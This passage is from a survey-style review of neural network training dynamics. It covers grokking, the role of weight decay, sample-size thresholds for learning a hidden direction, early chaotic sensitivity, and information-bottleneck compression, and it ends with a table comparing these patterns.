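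### Grokking as a late change of features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a grokking network starts in the lazy regime and enters the rich regime late. It first fits the training data with its initial features, much as kernel regression would. These features are poorly suited to the task, so the fit doesn't carry over to new examples. The features then change slowly until the network generalizes.

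Grokking requires an initial kernel that is poorly aligned with the labels, training that starts in the lazy regime, and a dataset of intermediate size. The network never generalises if it has too few examples, and if it has very many, the training and validation losses fall together. The plateaus seen in networks that never repeat an example therefore cannot be grokking.

The main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of the input's component along one direction. With $d$ inputs, kernel regression needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, but a network that learns features needs only about $d$. For 100 inputs, grokking is therefore possible between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples. The network's initial kernel is biased toward linear functions, although the target has no linear part. The network initially moves toward a linear fit to the labels, which makes the validation loss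 rise. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights begin to align with the target direction, and the validation loss falls. This differs from silent alignment, even judged by validation loss alone, because the weights had not aligned with the target direction before that loss began to fall.

Kumar and colleagues controlled the grokking delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$, the inverse of the richness parameter $\gamma$. A larger $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and a small enough one removed it. They found the same effect on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. Increasing $\gamma$ therefore shortens the grokking delay, but it lengthens a plateau in the training loss. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor, lazy initialisation and recommends smaller initial weights or larger targets. However,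 smaller initial weights can cause or lengthen an ordinary plateau.

Whether a network groks also depends on the labels. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel, which are the patterns it can fit independently of one another. With the strongest eigenvector as the target, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th strongest, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised.

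### What weight decay does

Many early explanations of grokking relied on weight decay. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network still grokked, and its weights grew during training. Weight decay is therefore not necessary, but it can start the transition or speed it up. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes how training quickly approaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts to the rich one. According to the paper, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay.

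Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain how weight decay could drive the change in features. Their theory covers ReLU networks with $L$ layers and no biases, among others. If the kernel is fixed during the initial fit, the share of the target left unlearned along a kernel direction of strength $\Lambda$ is

$$\frac{L\lambda}{\Lambda + L\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. In a two-layer network with $\lambda = 0.01$, this is 0.2% for a direction of strength 10 but 50% for one of strength 0.02. Training accuracy can be perfect despite these errors, because the right answer only needs the highest score. The errors keep changing the kernel, mostly along directions that the initial features represented badly.

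For a single direction that the task needs, Pracher and colleagues reduce this process to

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{c}{\Lambda + 2\lambda} - \Lambda\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the task and the network. The factor $2\lambda$ makes the process slow, and in training steps the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ for learning rate $\eta$. The time to the first rise in validation accuracy followed this rule in a grid of 7,560 small networks trained on addition modulo 23. A smaller grid of transformers followed it too, although the theory does not strictly apply to them.

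This resembles a growth stage, because a useful direction gets stronger until the predictions change. But the right-hand side of the equation shrinks as $\Lambda$ rises, so growth is fastest at the start of the slow period, unlike exponential growth away from a saddle point. Accuracy can still jump, because an answer becomes correct only when the correct score exceeds the highest incorrect score, and many answers may change at about the same time. The theory assumes that the direction is known and that errors along it strengthen it, so it does not explain how the network selects that direction.

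Too much weight decay prevents learning. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths. All the runs grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1, and grokking was about six times faster at 1 than at 0.1. Only three of the ten runs grokked at 2, and none at 5. None grokked at 0.01 or below either, but those runs may have needed more time. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, a run at 0.01 would take about ten times as long to grok as one at 0.1.

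A linear model can also grok, so the $1/\lambda$ rule is not evidence that features are changing. Suppose the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the target is $x_1$, but $x_2$ is zero in every training example. A small dataset can easily miss an input direction like this. The weight $w_1$ starts at 0, $w_2$ starts at 10, and the weight decay is 0.01. The model fits the training data by about $t = 5$. Since $w_2$ has no effect on the training examples, it changes only through weight decay, as $10e^{-0.01t}$.

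If both inputs vary equally in new examples, the model gets the sign of the answer right 53% of the time just after the fit, 58% at $t = 100$, 70% at 200, 85% at 300 and 94% at 400. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. The kernel never changes, and the useful weight is almost correct from the beginning. The delay is only the time a useless weight takes to shrink, rather than the time a useful one takes to grow.

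*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives exact laws for this kind of decay in linear models trained with momentum. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that such models produce the same timing as theirs. Their evidence for feature learning comes instead from the kernel of a network trained on addition modulo 97. The periodic patterns that the task requires became stronger in the kernel between steps 3,000 and 20,000, even after they removed changes in the kernel's overall size. Training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

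Grokking matches the two-stage account only in part. Pracher and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues, who found that a network learning modular addition gradually formed a circuit for the task while its validation accuracy was flat. Quiet features similarly form before a drop in the loss. But in grokking, the network has already fitted its training data, and it often starts with large weights rather than small ones. Its weights can also grow or shrink during the transition, so growth in magnitude is not common to all cases. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal role of the weights' overall size is still unclear.

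### A threshold in examples per input

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied a form of grokking that requires neither weight decay nor a change from lazy to rich training. In their main example, they train a single neuron to fit the target $(v\cdot x)^2$ on a fixed set of $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. The neuron's weights start as a random unit vector, and every training step uses all the examples. Whether the neuron finds $v$ depends on $n/d$.

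The direction is hard to find because $x$ and $-x$ have the same label, so no function of the label is correlated with $v\cdot x$. Montanari and Wang call such directions hard. They prove that, for very large $n$ and $d$, the weights remain uncorrelated with hard directions after any fixed number of steps. The neuron's weights change during these steps, but in this example the neuron only overfits the training data.

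The gradient then becomes small, and the next stage depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves along one direction, and a negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards. Most eigenvalues form a continuous band. When $n/d$ is above a threshold, a separate negative eigenvalue appears below the band, and its direction is correlated with $v$. Below the threshold, none of the directions with the lowest eigenvalues is correlated with $v$, so the curvature gives no useful direction for escape.

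For a neuron with the GeLU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU, the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per input. In simulations with up to 4,000 inputs, the success rate rose from almost zero to almost one near this value. The best known method needs only 0.5 examples per input, so gradient descent uses the data inefficiently. Its first ten steps raise the number of examples needed for the useful negative eigenvalue to appear, from 4.35 per input at the random starting point to about 5.85.

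Just above the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is barely separate from the band, and the neuron escapes slowly. With 5,000 inputs, the neuron never learned the direction at 5 examples per input, but learned it in about 300 steps at 10 and about 100 at 15. At 50, it learned quickly, with almost no gap between the training and validation losses. Grokking was therefore clearest when the dataset was only moderately larger than the minimum.

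One run with 17.5 examples per input, or 87,500 in total, bears on claim (b). The training loss fell first, while the validation loss stayed near its starting value and the neuron remained nearly perpendicular to $v$. The neuron turned towards $v$ only as the validation loss fell, so a flat validation loss does not prove that the network is forming the right direction. Before the validation loss fell, the direction was present in the curvature of the loss but barely in the weights, so a probe of the weights would have found little.

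As in the single-neuron model of Ben Arous and colleagues, the neuron must turn a little before the validation loss visibly falls, but most of the turning happens while the loss is falling.

The same task could show silent alignment with a different starting point. Montanari and Wang also consider tiny initial weights and an activation function that is quadratic near zero. The gradient is then negligible at first, and training repeatedly multiplies the weight vector by nearly the same matrix. This turns the vector towards the matrix's strongest direction while the vector is still too short to affect the loss much. Whether the direction forms before the loss falls therefore depends on the starting weights and the activation function as well as the target.

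The results about the Hessian are proved. A heuristic argument and the simulations support the claim that the negative eigenvalue controls later learning, but this claim has not yet been proved.

### Early chaos and the later cone

Another way to divide training is by how much a small disturbance affects the result. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, trained pairs of image networks on CIFAR-10 with the same initial weights and random batches. At a chosen step, they changed one network's weights by an amount of size $10^{-7}$, and later compared the two.

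An early change often led to a very different network. The two networks disagreed on many test images, and the loss rose steeply along the straight line between their weights, which suggests they had settled in separate valleys of the loss. The same change had little effect after about step 2,500 in VGG-16, a convolutional network, and after a point somewhere between steps 100 and 500 in ResNet-20. Zhou and colleagues call the early sensitivity the chaos effect.

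They also compared neural tangent kernels from different times in a single run, using one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. The kernel changed direction rapidly at first. From any later reference point, its distance rose for a while and then stayed nearly constant, as if the kernel were moving inside a narrow cone. For example, a kernel could have a fixed part and a changing part orthogonal to it. If the changing part is half as large as the fixed part and its values at well-separated times are uncorrelated, any two kernels from such times are 0.2 apart.

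The network is still learning useful features inside the cone, so its training there is not lazy. When Zhou and colleagues froze the features partway through training and continued with a linear approximation, test accuracy was generally higher the later they made the switch.

Neither effect requires a flat loss, because the boundary between the phases is where the outcome becomes stable. A plateau doesn't have to be chaotic either. The two-weight network that starts at 0.001 has a long, stable plateau. A change of $10^{-7}$ at the start is one part in ten thousand. It grows at the same exponential rate as the weights, so it is still about one part in ten thousand just before the drop, and it moves the drop by at most about 0.0001 units of time.

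The chaotic phase might still include a selection stage, since the network seems to settle on a particular solution during that phase. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the kernel was becoming more aligned with the task, and a kernel can end up in a cone around features that suit the task badly. They also only conjectured the link between the two effects, and they tested only image classifiers.

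### Fitting and compression

The oldest of these claims uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and about the label. Both rose during a short fitting phase, then information about the input fell during a much longer compression phase. They suggested that this compression comes from the randomness of training on small batches and explains why networks generalise.

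*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, updating a 2018 conference paper) argued that the measurement produces the second phase. An activation that can take any real value usually identifies a continuous input exactly, so its mutual information with that input is infinite. To get a finite number, researchers sort the activations into bins, and the result depends on how they choose the bins.

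The original experiment used a tanh network and 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Increasing small weights spreads the activations over more bins, which raises the measured information. Large weights push most activations close to −1 or 1. If a single tanh unit has a weight of 100 and a standard Gaussian input, about 99% of its activations fall in the two outermost bins, and the measured information is only slightly more than one bit. Compression in such a network is therefore a sign that the weights have grown.

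In Saxe and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks showed no compression phase in their hidden layers, and this held across several ways of estimating the information. Tanh networks compressed equally well when every step used the whole dataset, so random batches were not the cause. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks discarded information about it while fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

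Later studies have not settled the matter. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) accepts that mutual information with the input cannot accurately measure compression in ordinary deterministic networks, except in limited cases. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a review by Geiger that is skeptical of a general compression phase, and a study by Lorenzen and colleagues that found compression consistently only in the output layer. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) also describes the evidence as inconsistent, but cites work that equates falling mutual information with representations moving geometrically closer together.

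Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, developed the geometric version and connected it to grokking. They measured how widely the features of each class spread around their average, after dividing all features by the largest feature's length so that growth in overall size can't produce the effect. They proved that a narrower spread tightens an upper bound on the error for new examples. When a little noise is added to the features, a narrower spread also limits the information they carry about the input beyond what the label provides.

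In their theorem, the time to fit the training data does not depend on the weight decay $\lambda$, but the time for the classes to contract is proportional to $1/\lambda$. Contraction can therefore come much later than the fit when weight decay is weak. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the spread within classes fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted its training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen sooner. Estimates of the excess information also fell, although some were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

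Sakamoto and Sato thus give a plausible common cause for grokking and compression when weight decay is present. They had to enlarge the usual initial weights eightfold to produce grokking on the digits, so the result does not show that ordinary networks have a separate compression phase. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) also compares the timing of the two patterns and describes compression as a shift from memorisation to abstraction. Both patterns begin after a network has fitted its data, when the drop in loss described by the two-stage account is already over.

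### The patterns side by side

| Pattern | Defining measurement | What is flat at first | What changes meanwhile | What ends the first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent alignment | Kernel alignment compared with the loss | Training and validation loss | Weight directions | Weights grow enough to affect the output |
| Quiet features | Probe accuracy compared with validation loss | Validation loss, at least roughly | Intermediate results form | Not yet known |
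| Grokking | Delay between training and validation performance | Validation performance | Features improve, or useless weights fade | Enough predictions on new examples change |
| Sample-size threshold | Correlation with the target direction at different values of $n/d$ | Validation loss | The neuron overfits | Escape along a direction of negative curvature |
| Chaos and cone | Effect of a tiny disturbance, and distance between kernels | Nothing needs to be flat | The kernel turns rapidly | The outcome becomes stable, for unknown reasons |
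| Fitting and compression | Mutual information with the input and the label | Nothing needs to be flat | Information about both rises | Tanh units saturate, or classes contract |
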